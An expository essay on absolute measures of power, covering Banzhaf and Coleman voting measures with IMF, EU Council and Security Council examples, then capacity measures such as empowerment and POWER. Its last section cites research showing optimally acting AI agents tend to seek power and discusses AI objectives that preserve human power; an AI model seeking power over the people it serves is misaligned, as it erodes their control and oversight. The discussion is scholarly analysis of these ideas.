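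Suppose instead that the quota is a real task whose difficulty doesn't change, such as building a bridge that takes three crews. If three villages have one crew each, they can build it only if all three agree, so each village has a swing in 1 of 4 splits. With two crews each, any two villages are enough, and each has a swing in 2 of 4 splits. With three crews each, any village can build the bridge alone, so each has a swing only when both of the others decline. Each village's absolute Banzhaf measure is back to 1/4, although it no longer needs the others' help. The measure is the probability that a party's choice changes the outcome, rather than the party's ability to get something done, and that probability is lower when others could do the job without it.

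The same rise and fall occurs in a measure that counts contributions to an outcome with more support than it needs, so ignoring those contributions does not explain it. The Recursive Measure, which Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) propose in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, gives a voter full credit for deciding the outcome and none for being on the losing side. When an outcome has support to spare, they remove its supporters one at a time and average the voter's credit over the resulting divisions. If all three villages support a bridge that any two could build, no village is decisive, but each gets a credit of 2/3. The measure satisfies all five of the paper's requirements concerning voters who can veto proposals, whereas the absolute Banzhaf measure fails four. For the villages, it gives 0.417, 0.667 and 0.417 as the crews increase.

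The number and importance of decisions don't affect the measure either, because it is a probability for a single vote. A council member with a measure of 0.375 decides an average of 3.75 votes a year if the council holds ten, and 7.5 if it holds twenty. The measure is the same in both cases, and it would not change if the council went from choosing park benches to setting the national budget.

### A ceiling on the total

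The total of the absolute measures can vary within limits. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that, for an odd number of voters, simple majority gives the largest total of any rule under which extra support never makes a proposal fail. When the number of voters, n, is large, this maximum is about √(2n/π).

By Penrose's identity, a voter's absolute Banzhaf measure equals the probability of agreeing with the outcome minus the probability of disagreeing with it. The sum over all voters is therefore the average number who agree minus the average number who disagree. Simple majority makes this total as large as possible because it always sides with the larger group. With five voters, 2 of the 32 possible divisions are unanimous, 10 are four to one and 20 are three to two, so the total under simple majority is (2 × 5 + 10 × 3 + 20 × 1)/32, or 1.875.

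| Rule for five voters | Level of the strongest | Level of the weakest | Total | Share of the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 20% |
| Weights 35, 20, 15, 15, 15; quota 51 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 1.5625 | 44% |
| One member decides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Unanimity | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 20% |

If a five-member council that decides by simple majority hands all its decisions to one member, that member's level rises from 0.375 to 1 and the others' levels fall to zero. The total drops from 1.875 to 1. In this case the absolute measure correctly reflects the concentration of power, and it also shows that the other four together lose more than the dictator gains. The total can't fall below four times the probability that a proposal passes times the probability that it fails, according to *Approximating the Influence of a monotone Boolean function in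 O(√n) query complexity*, a 2011 paper on estimating total influence. When passing and failing are equally likely, this limit is 1, so a dictatorship has the lowest total possible for such a rule.

However, a low total isn't a sign of dictatorship, because the total also falls when a rule makes it hard for anyone to change the outcome. Under unanimity, the total is only 0.3125, although all five members are equal. Detecting concentration requires comparing the members' individual levels.

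The ceiling also limits shared growth. In a body with an odd number of members that already decides by simple majority, the total is as high as it can go, so a new rule can raise one member's level only by lowering another's. Everyone's level can rise only if the existing rule keeps the total below its maximum, as unanimity does. A society that decides by simple majority could become vastly more capable without any voter's level rising, and those levels would still be the highest that equal voters can have.

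### Larger electorates

When the electorate grows, each voter's absolute Banzhaf measure falls, even if all voters remain equal. Under simple majority, a voter has a swing only when the others are evenly divided. The probability of this is approximately √(2/(πn)) when the number of voters, n, is large. It is about 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001. Quadrupling the number of voters halves each voter's measure but doubles the total.

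Suppose only the 10,001 men in a town can vote, and the town then extends the vote to 10,001 women. Each man's level falls by about 29%, each woman's rises from zero to the same level as a man's, and the total grows by about 41%. The men lose in both level and share, but influence is less concentrated than before. Falling levels need as much interpretation as falling shares, because the levels of most existing voters can fall while influence spreads more widely.

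Penrose applied the square root to federations, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. A citizen influences a world assembly only if the citizen is decisive in their own country and that country's delegate is decisive in the assembly. If one country has four times as many voters as another, its citizens are half as likely to be decisive at home, so the larger country's delegate needs twice the power to give them equal influence. Each delegate's absolute measure should therefore be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

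These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each voter decides by a fair coin toss. If each voter in an electorate of 10,001 says yes with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5, the chance that the others tie falls from about 1 in 125 to less than 1 in 370,000. Penrose defended the assumption by arguing that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions. Felsenthal and Machover defend it by comparing equal voting power to equality before the law, which people can have without being equally successful. On their view, the measure describes only the influence that the voting rule itself provides. This is a good reason to use it when designing a constitution, but not when tracking who gets their way as an economy grows. Penrose's square root also depends on the model. Napel describes another model, in which policies lie along a scale and people in the same constituency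 tend to agree. In that model, equal influence requires power in proportion to population itself.

### Weighting votes by what is at stake

The simplest way to make the measure respond to growth is to multiply it by the importance of each decision. A thought experiment from Felsenthal and Machover shows why. A council is about to vote on a bill that will bring you £1 million if it passes and cost you £1 million if it fails. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' opinions, and one member offers to sell you their vote. The most you should pay is that member's absolute measure times £1 million. Buying the vote turns a coin toss into a certain yes, which raises the chance of passage by half the measure, and passage is worth £2 million more to you than failure. If the measure is 0.375, the vote is worth £375,000. If the stakes rise to £10 million either way, it is worth £3.75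 million.

This extends to a hypothetical council of five, including a chair. The council decides some matters by simple majority, and the chair decides the others alone. Each member's level of influence is now the sum, over all decisions, of their absolute Banzhaf measure for that decision times the amount at stake, in millions of pounds.

| | Decided by majority | Decided by the chair | Level of the chair | Level of each other member | Total | Share of the chair |
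|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 18.75 | 20% |
| All stakes triple | 30 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 56.25 | 20% |
| Unequal growth | 15 | 15 | 20.625 | 5.625 | 43.125 | 48% |
| Transfer | 5 | 5 | 6.875 | 1.875 | 14.375 | 48% |
| Growth with a loss | 5 | 25 | 26.875 | 1.875 | 34.375 | 78% |

The chair has the same share after unequal growth as after the transfer, but the other members have three times as much influence after unequal growth. Weighting by stakes therefore distinguishes changes that look the same when measured by shares. The transfer lowers the total, although £10 million is still at stake, because each pound controlled by one person adds 1 to the total, while each pound controlled by majority vote adds 1.875.

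Weighting by stakes brings back the problem of the missing unit, because somebody has to decide how many pounds a change in the divorce laws is worth, and to whom. As Machover stresses, what a voter stands to gain or lose differs from person to person and from bill to bill, and the voting rule contains no information about it. Weighting can work for a budget, where the amounts are known and everyone values a pound in much the same way, but it is much less convincing for a legislature's whole agenda.

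Higher stakes also increase what people can lose. A member of the five-person majority is on the losing side in 31.25% of votes. If the council gains the power to seize its members' houses, every member's weighted influence rises with the stakes, but the members might well prefer that the council didn't have that power. The weighted measure is the value of having a vote, given that the decision will be made. It doesn't include the harm or benefit of making the decision collectively.

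### Games whose total worth grows

Another fix is to drop the fixed prize and apply the Shapley value to what people can produce. Suppose A and B can each earn £2 million alone, or a total of £6 million together. With two players, a player's Shapley value is the average of what they can earn alone and what they add by joining the other. Here each adds £4 million, so each has a value of £3 million.

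Now A acquires a technology that lets A earn £10 million alone and the two earn £16 million together. A's value becomes £12 million and B's £4 million. B's share falls from 50% to 25%, but B is £1 million better off. If the two could earn only £12 million together, B would add nothing beyond the £2 million B can earn alone. The values would then be £10 million and £2 million, so B would lose £1 million while the total doubled. The change in B's level depends on whether A still needs B, which can't be determined from the total worth of the game.

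This version handles growth well because the total comes from the description of the game instead of being fixed at one. But it estimates income from bargaining, which is only one use of influence, and it requires a payoff that the players can divide like money. Its foundations are also in doubt. Shapley derived the value from conditions that a reasonable theory of bargaining should meet, but Felsenthal and Machover argue that no convincing general theory exists for more than two players. The method suits two firms dividing a profit better than a legislature deciding whether to go to war.

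### Sensitivity to what people want

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) responds to the complaint by political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis that power indices leave out preferences, strategies and most of the institutions that matter. It measures a person's power in a given situation by how far the outcome would move if that person's action or preferred outcome moved slightly. Averaging over the situations that might arise gives the person's expected power. The absolute Banzhaf measure is the special case in which the only actions are yes and no and everyone votes at random.

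When three voters choose a tax rate by simple majority, the middle of their favourite rates wins. If the middle voter's favourite rises by one point, so does the result, so that voter's power is 1. Each of the other two could shift their favourite a little without changing the result, so their power is 0.

Their larger example has an agenda setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, four of whom must accept it. Policies lie between 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. A voter accepts any proposal up to twice their favourite policy, because anything higher is worse for them than the status quo. The agenda setter therefore has to satisfy the voter with the second-lowest favourite. If that voter would accept the agenda setter's favourite policy, the agenda setter gets it and has a power of 1. Otherwise, the outcome is twice that voter's favourite, so that voter has a power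 of 2.

When all the favourites are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agenda setter's expected power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. The total for the agenda setter and all the voters is 1.375, since the method doesn't require the values to add up to one. The agenda setter has over four times the influence of a single voter, which a count of votes would not show because the agenda setter doesn't vote.

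Napel and Widgrén distinguish power from success. They imagine a group of boys who vote on their leader's plans for the afternoon. The leader's little brother has no vote, but he usually wants what the leader wants, so the plans suit him better than they suit the boys who vote. An earlier index, which compared outcomes with people's wishes, would have ranked him above them. Penrose could infer influence from success only because his voters' opinions were independent. When opinions are related, a group may be very satisfied with outcomes it has no influence over.

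Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that a preference-based power index is impossible and that assessments of influence should ignore preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2005) replied in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that preferences help determine both the actual and the potential outcomes of social interaction. Both sides have a point. If the middle voter on taxes becomes the most extreme, someone else becomes the middle voter and acquires all the power, although no rule or resource has changed. Averaging over possible preferences removes much of this instability, but the results then depend on which preferences the researcher considers likely.

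Because sensitivity is a ratio, it can miss growth in society's total power. If the range of possible policies expands from 0–1 to 0–10 and everyone's favourite policy scales in proportion, the outcome still moves by the same amount for each unit that a favourite moves. The agenda setter's power is still 0.625 and each voter's is still 0.15, even though they can now choose among policies that were previously out of reach.

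Napel and Widgrén mention two variants that would respond to growth in society's total power. One replaces the change in the outcome with the change in somebody's utility, so that power rises when the same decision matters more to people. The result then depends on whose utility is used. Their example is the right to pardon an unknown convict, which may mean nothing to the person who holds it and everything to the convict. The other variant measures the widest range of outcomes that a person's choice could span, given the most favourable behaviour by everyone else. If the range of policies grew tenfold, so would this measure. Napel and Widgrén consider it reasonable but coarse, since in a yes-or-no vote it is 1 for everyone who is ever decisive. A dictator and one of seven members bound by unanimity would both score 1.

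## The power to act, to prevent and to initiate

A voter's absolute Banzhaf measure can rise even when the voter loses a veto, as happened to three voters in the four-voter example when the fourth received a vote. In 1971 James Coleman, an American sociologist, defined separate measures of a voter's ability to block proposals and ability to get them passed, and a third measure of how easily the whole body can reach a decision.

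### Decisions as actions

Coleman objected to treating a vote as a contest for a prize, and his measures follow from that objection. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he described the usual problem as "controlling the action of the collectivity". Without a fixed prize, the members' powers need not add up to a constant.

A second consequence, which the economist Dennis Leech (2002) points out in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, is that the quota need not be more than half the votes. Game theorists usually require this because two separate groups can't both win if winning means taking a prize. But two groups can both take the same action. Where anyone may raise the fire alarm, each person is a winning coalition, and it does no harm if several people raise it at once. Leech calls the usual restriction "little more than a bad habit", and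 Coleman's measures work with any quota.

### Three measures and an identity

A body of n members has 2^n possible coalitions, including the empty one. Let w be the number that win, and let h be the number of swings that a particular member has. Each swing corresponds to one winning coalition that would lose if the member left, and to one losing coalition that would win if the member joined. Coleman's measures are:

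- the body's power to act, A = w/2^n;
- the member's power to prevent action, P = h/w;
- the member's power to initiate action, I = h/(2^n − w).

If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, all three are probabilities. A is the chance that a proposal passes. P is the chance that the member could have blocked a proposal, given that it passed, and I is the chance that the member could have carried it, given that it failed.

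Before the fourth voter receives a vote, 2 of the 16 coalitions win and the first voter has two swings, so A is 1/8, P is 1 and I is 1/7. Afterwards, 5 coalitions win and the first voter has three swings, so A is 5/16, P is 3/5 and I is 3/11. The first voter is now less able to block proposals and more able to get them passed. P equals 1 only for a member with a veto, and I equals 1 only for a member who can act alone, so both equal 1 for a dictator.

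The absolute Banzhaf measure, ψ, is h/2^(n−1). Multiplying P by A cancels w and leaves h/2^n, which is half of ψ. Multiplying I by 1 − A cancels the number of losing coalitions and also leaves h/2^n. Therefore

ψ = 2PA = 2I(1 − A).

The factor of two arises because each split of the other voters that gives a member a swing produces two full divisions, one in which the member votes yes and the proposal passes, and one in which the member votes no and it fails. P counts only the first kind and I only the second. Adding the two gives ψ = PA + I(1 − A), an average of P and I weighted by how often proposals pass and fail. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never took this step.

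For a given rule, P and I are each the member's swings divided by a number that is the same for all members. Scaling either so that the members' values add up to one gives the normalized Banzhaf index, so Coleman's measures add nothing to Banzhaf's when power is measured as a share. They also add nothing under simple majority rule with an odd number of equal voters, where A is 1/2 and P, I and ψ are all equal. Under other rules, P, I and ψ can be very different, although many researchers concluded from the identical shares that Coleman had added nothing to Banzhaf.

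### Five equal members

Suppose a council has five members with one vote each, and the number of yes votes it needs to act falls from five to one.

| Yes votes needed | Power to act (A) | Power to prevent (P) | Power to initiate (I) | Absolute measure (ψ) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.031 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0625 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 20% |
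| 2 | 0.813 | 0.154 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 (anyone can act) | 0.969 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.0625 | 20% |

Under unanimity, only 1 of the 32 coalitions wins. A is 1/32, and each member could have blocked the single success but could have carried only 1 of the 31 proposals that fail. If any one member can act alone, 31 coalitions win. A is 31/32, and each member could have blocked only 1 of the 31 successes but could have prevented the single failure, which happens when nobody wants to act. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) compares these two extremes and notes that every member has the same share under both. The members' absolute measures are also the same, 1/16, so they don't show whether the council can almost never act or can almost never be stopped from acting.

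Coleman's measures also explain why the absolute measures of the three bridge-building villages rise and then fall as each village goes from one crew to two and then three. A village's power to initiate rises from 1/7 to 1/2 to 1, while its power to prevent falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/7. Growth that lets each party act alone gives everyone more power to start things and less power to stop others, just as workers lose bargaining power from a strike if their employer can produce without them. A fourth crew would change nothing, because a village's power to initiate can't rise above 1.

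Whether the parties should welcome this change depends on the action. Leech reports Coleman's other example, a group of farmers whose land adjoins a stream. Any of them can pollute it without asking the rest, so each farmer's power to initiate pollution is 1, while their power to prevent it is very small. Cleaning up the stream would probably take a majority vote. With five farmers, the group's power to act is 31/32 for polluting and 1/2 for cleaning up. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) used this kind of difference to explain why public nuisances are so hard to restrain.

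The farmer example also shows that the two kinds of power depend on what we call the action. If the action is keeping the stream clean, it requires all five farmers, so each has a veto. One farmer's ability to pollute is therefore a power to initiate if the action is polluting the stream, and a power to prevent if the action is keeping it clean. Swapping yes and no swaps P with I and A with 1 − A, and leaves ψ unchanged. In a legislature, it is usually obvious what to call the action, because existing law stays in force unless a bill passes. Outside formal institutions, we have to decide what counts as leaving things as they are before we can say which power has grown.

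### What a veto costs in the IMF

In 1943, when Britain and the United States were planning the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Americans proposed that major decisions should need four-fifths of the votes. They then had 33% of the votes, so the rule would have given them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He wrote that the American rule would limit the United States' power to make changes "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes". The Americans got their way, and in 1969 the requirement rose to 85% so that the United States could contribute less money and still keep its veto.

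Leech tested Keynes's argument on the IMF's Board of Governors, using the votes its 178 member countries held in 1999. The United States had 17.55% of the votes.

| Majority required | Power of the Board to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | US absolute measure | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 25.4% |
| 60% | 0.219 | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.432 | 15.9% |
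| 70% | 0.032 | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 8.2% |
| 85% | 0.000012 | 1 | 0.000012 | 0.000025 | 3.6% |

Replacing a simple majority rule with an 85% rule raises the United States' power to prevent from 0.764 to 1 and cuts its power to initiate from 0.764 to about 1 in 80,000. On these figures, Keynes understated the loss. Japan, with 6.3% of the votes, could also have blocked 99.8% of the proposals that pass under the 85% rule, although it has no formal veto.

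The shares change much less than the absolute measures. The United States' share falls to about a seventh of its earlier value, while its absolute measure falls to about one thirty-thousandth. Mexico's absolute measure, which can be calculated from Leech's figures, falls from about 0.034 to about 0.0000125, but its share rises from 1.12% to 1.80% because the total falls even more steeply.

Leech recommends simple majorities for all decisions, and argues that the United States should support them if it wants more influence. But the figures assume that 178 countries vote at random, so 85% of the votes almost never fall on the same side. In practice the IMF avoids formal votes and talks until its members reach a consensus. Leech replies that everyone knows who could win a vote, and that this knowledge affects the bargaining. That is a good reason to think the rules matter, but it gives less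 support to the estimated size of the effect. If members negotiate until enough of them agree, the United States loses much less of its power to initiate than the table indicates, and its veto remains just as effective. The absolute measure also leaves out the Americans' distrust of the new institutions, which made them care more about stopping the institutions than about using them.

### Blocking power in the European Union's Council

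Governments made a similar choice when they negotiated the Treaty of Nice in 2000. Leech (2001), in *Designing the Voting System for the Council of the European Union*, calculated that under the treaty the Council's power to act would be 0.083 with 15 member states and a threshold of 71.3% of the votes, and about 0.02 with 27 members and a threshold of 73.9%.

The six-member Council of 1958 could act far more easily, since 14 of its 64 possible coalitions were winning, which gives a power to act of 0.219. France could defeat 10 of those 14 (71%) by leaving, and could make 10 of the 50 losing coalitions (20%) win by joining. Under the Nice rules for 15 members, Leech finds that France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom could each block 73.5% of the proposals that pass. By Coleman's identity, each could carry only 6.6% of those that fail. France's power to prevent hardly changed, but its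 power to initiate fell by two-thirds.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome in 1958. Under the Nice rules, by changing its vote, it could block 12.5% of successful proposals and carry about 1.1% of unsuccessful ones. Leech concludes that governments worried too much about their blocking power, and that a lower threshold would increase every country's overall influence. A government might still resist a lower threshold because, in Leech's figures, its power to prevent rises steadily with the threshold, and it needs that power when it expects to disagree with the others.

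### The Security Council before and after enlargement

Coleman applied his method to the United Nations Security Council and found it "nearly immobilized originally". At first, the Council had 11 members and needed seven yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. Since 1965 it has had 15 members and needed nine yes votes, again including all five. *Squaring the circle* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Council's power to act fell from 2.78% to 2.59% with this change. These figures treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without stopping a resolution.

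The vetoes account for almost all of the Council's inability to act. If each of the five permanent members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, all five vote yes only 1 time in 32. The Council would therefore act only 3.1% of the time even if the other members always voted yes.

The enlargement made the Council as a whole less able to act, but not every member lost influence. By the same method of counting, a permanent member's power to prevent stayed at 1, while its power to initiate fell from 2.86% to 2.66%. An elected member could block 9.9% of successful proposals, up from 8.8%, and its power to initiate rose from 0.25% to 0.26%. The enlargement also added four elected seats.

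### Individuals and corporate actors

The Security Council's members are states, and a citizen can influence it only by influencing a government. In *Loss of Power* (1973), Coleman examined what happens to people who act through organizations in this way. He began with an observation by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means that modern organizations separate the right to benefit from a resource from the right to decide how to use it. A person who buys shares or joins a trade union gives up direct control to benefit more. Coleman thought people gained these benefits "at the price of loss of power", and he wanted to calculate how much power they lost.

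In Coleman's model, as Leech presents it, society is one large voting body whose members are individuals and organizations ("corporate actors"). A person's power through an organization is their power within it multiplied by the organization's power in society. Joining increases a person's power if this product is larger than the power they would have alone. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) uses the same product to study parties in a hypothetical legislature of 100 members. A larger party has more power over the legislature, but each of its members has less control over the party.

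For example, suppose nine people decide everything by simple majority. Some of them form a bloc, settle its position by an internal majority vote, and then all vote the same way.

| Size of the bloc | Bloc's power in society | Member's power within the bloc | Member's power through the bloc | Power of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | – | – | – | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.156 |
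| 5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 | – |

When three of the nine people form a bloc, each member's power rises from 0.273 to 0.391, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.156. A bloc of five decides everything, so the outsiders have no power. But its members have less power than members of a bloc of three, because each has less say within the bloc. If all nine people form three blocs of three, each has a power of 0.25, less than the 0.273 they started with.

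The power of the bloc of three (0.781) is less than the sum of its members' earlier levels (0.820), as it was for France, Germany and Belgium in the Council of 1958. Yet all three members gained. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, prove that this can happen in general, and call the "total influence" of a group acting separately "rather meaningless". To find out whether people gain from organizing, we have to compare each person's level before and after.

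Coleman's product can also distinguish how much power a person has from how that power compares with an organization's. If an organization with 10,001 equal members decides by simple majority, each member has a power of about 0.8% within it. If the organization's power in society is 0.5, each member's power in society through it is 0.4%. If the organization's power doubles to 1, each member's doubles to 0.8%, and the organization remains 125 times as powerful as any one member. If its managers also take over most of the decisions, and each member's power within it falls to 0.2%, each member's power in society falls to 0.2%, half of what it was at the start. The organization is then 500 times as powerful as the member. A shareholder in this position could receive larger dividends every year while losing influence both in absolute terms and relative to the company.

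Coleman developed these ideas in a book of lectures, *Power and the Structure of Society*. According to Kirkus Reviews (1973), he divided society into individuals and corporate actors, and the corporate actors seemed to have more power. His suggested remedies included creating opposing centres of power inside each organization and returning power to owners or parents, for example through school vouchers. In the model, the first remedy might raise a person's power within the organization, while the second would let people decide for themselves. The model is easier to apply to a federation or a parliament than to a whole society, which has no quota and no agreed list of votes. Leech declined to apply the general version for a similar reason. He suggested comparing a European country's power in the IMF when it votes alone with its power when the European Union votes as a bloc.

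### Stakes, correlated votes and agendas

Like the absolute Banzhaf measure, Coleman's three probabilities don't account for how important a body's decisions are. Leech and Leech mention this as a common criticism of studies of relative voting power. A person may gain power to initiate many minor decisions and lose power to prevent one that could ruin them, and the measures don't show which change is more important.

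The measures also assume that members vote independently. If the five permanent members of the Security Council always agreed, and were as likely to say yes as no, the Council's power to act would be 41% instead of 2.6%. It would also be 41% if the five committed to voting with the majority among them. Coleman recognized that a coalition inside a body can raise or lower the body's power to act, depending on how restrictive the coalition's own rules are.

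Hosli and colleagues estimated the correlations between the permanent members' votes from their records in the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2002. These correlations had a negligible effect on the power to act. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote together, as did Russia and China, but the two groups tended to oppose each other, so the effects roughly cancelled out. However, the calculation assumes that each country votes yes half the time. If each member independently voted yes 90% of the time, the Council would pass about 59% of proposals. Votes against proposals are rare in the Council, partly because members usually don't call a vote on a proposal they expect to fail.

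Countries with the same formal power can also use it very differently. The United States didn't need its veto before 1970, because it had enough allies to keep resolutions it opposed from coming to a vote. The Soviet Union, which was often isolated, used its veto 105 times in the same period. Coleman distinguished the formal power that a constitution gives people from the power they have in practice. In *Loss of Power*, he showed how to estimate power in practice from the variation in the number of yes votes.

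The power to initiate covers only proposals that reach a vote and doesn't include the ability to decide what is proposed. In 2004, France drafted a Security Council resolution on protecting children in armed conflict, which relied on a report listing the affected countries. Britain and Russia objected because the list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya. After private talks, "armed conflicts" became "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. The record of that vote shows no veto, although the threat of one had changed the text. Elected members may also avoid a topic because they expect a veto, and then no vote takes place.

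## Capacity to reach goals as an absolute measure

Capacity measures describe how many outcomes or goals an agent can achieve from its current situation. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot. Unlike Coleman's measures, capacity measures don't require a voting rule. The total capacity of all agents isn't fixed, so one agent's capacity can grow without anyone else's shrinking.

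### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) begins with what different creatures find useful. Sugar gives a bacterium more places it can move to, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting moves isn't enough, because several moves may lead to the same result and one move may lead to different results.

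Their solution treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the world to its own senses. Mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory, is the number of bits that a later sensor reading reveals on average about the action that came before it. It depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any pattern of actions can achieve, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

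E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions of the actions A,

where S is the later sensor reading. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has zero bits. An agent with perfect control over which of N distinguishable states comes about has log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. Eight such states give 3 bits, and each doubling adds one more. Unreliable control counts for less. If two buttons each produce the intended one of two results 90% of the time, their user has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

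Empowerment measures only an agent's potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, so a millionaire who never spends anything keeps all of their empowerment. It also leaves out effects the agent can't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never notice any result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment. An agent's empowerment therefore depends on which parts of the future we let it sense. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the single-agent definition doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

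A more serious weakness is that empowerment doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that decides which controls a person may use for three steps. One option is a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the person's four possible goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other option lets the person reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none of them. This gives only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard, and the person couldn't reach any of the goals.

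Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the controls do what people expect. If someone swaps the labels on two reliable buttons, a person who trusts the labels gets the wrong result every time but still has one bit of empowerment.

### POWER and its prior

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) added goals to the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to prove that an agent pursuing almost any goal optimally would tend to seek power, so they defined POWER as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number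 less than one, for every step of delay.

POWER averages this value over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can settle in whichever of k states it prefers then has a POWER of k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two. Everyone's POWER can therefore rise at once, but under this distribution it never exceeds 1. Going from 8 states to 16 raises it from 0.889 to 0.941, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 adds less than 0.0005. Empowerment rises by one bit in both cases. A rich society's growth can therefore look large or negligible, depending on which of these two reasonable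 scales we choose.

The distribution of reward functions, or prior, is the most disputed part of the definition. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the most POWER to a machine that has been shut down. They therefore consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. A state with more options has the higher POWER in at least as many rearrangements as a state with fewer. But this treats all rearrangements as equally important, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. People's goals certainly aren't spread evenly over all possible outcomes.

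Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects the prior because the person whose power is in question has one set of values, not a random one. He also objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck. For example, suppose life in a comfortable prison is worth between 0.8 and 1 under every reward function in the distribution, while each of two lives outside is worth between 0 and 1. If all values in these ranges are equally likely, a prisoner who can never leave has a POWER of 0.9, while a free person who can choose between the two lives outside has 0.67.

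### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace reward functions with a list of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained. A person's capability for a goal, C, is the probability that they would attain it if they tried, reduced for delay. It is calculated from a model of how that person and everyone else would behave. Individual power is then

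I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ).

If the person is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose, every C is 1 and the formula gives log₂ k bits, so eight such goals give 3 bits.

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 and makes reliable goals count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, four goals that each have a 50% chance of being reached add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, the same as a single sure goal, which is worth zero bits. Without the exponent, they would add up to 2, the same as two sure goals.

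The following values assume that every outcome is a possible goal, that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that delay doesn't matter.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome, no choice | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two outcomes, choice works 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Two outcomes, choice always works | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
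| Eight outcomes, choice always works | 3 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 1,024 outcomes, choice always works | 10 | 0.999 | 10 |

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from a list of conditions. Adding a goal that a person can't reach must not change their individual power, and the power a person has in unrelated areas of life must add up. Someone who can choose among eight jobs and, independently, among four places to live has 3 + 2 = 5 bits of power, because there are 32 combinations.

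Individual power correctly measures both cases that empowerment gets wrong. A person with the board of seven switches has no capability for any of the four goals, whereas the other controls provide all four, for an individual power of 2 bits. Swapped labels also affect the measure, because C depends on what the person would do with the buttons.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that when goals don't overlap, high individual power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee any individual power. They also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about four in five pairs of states. The conditions were favourable, since every outcome was a possible goal and no controls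 were scrambled.

### Ordering situations by the futures they allow

Unlike individual power, Oberman's first construction doesn't require a list of goals. Each plan a person could follow leads to a pattern of how much time they spend in each state taking each action, with the near future weighted more heavily. All the patterns the person could bring about form a set of inducible futures. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if its set contains all of the other's. Equivalently, the person could do at least as well in the first situation whatever they wanted.

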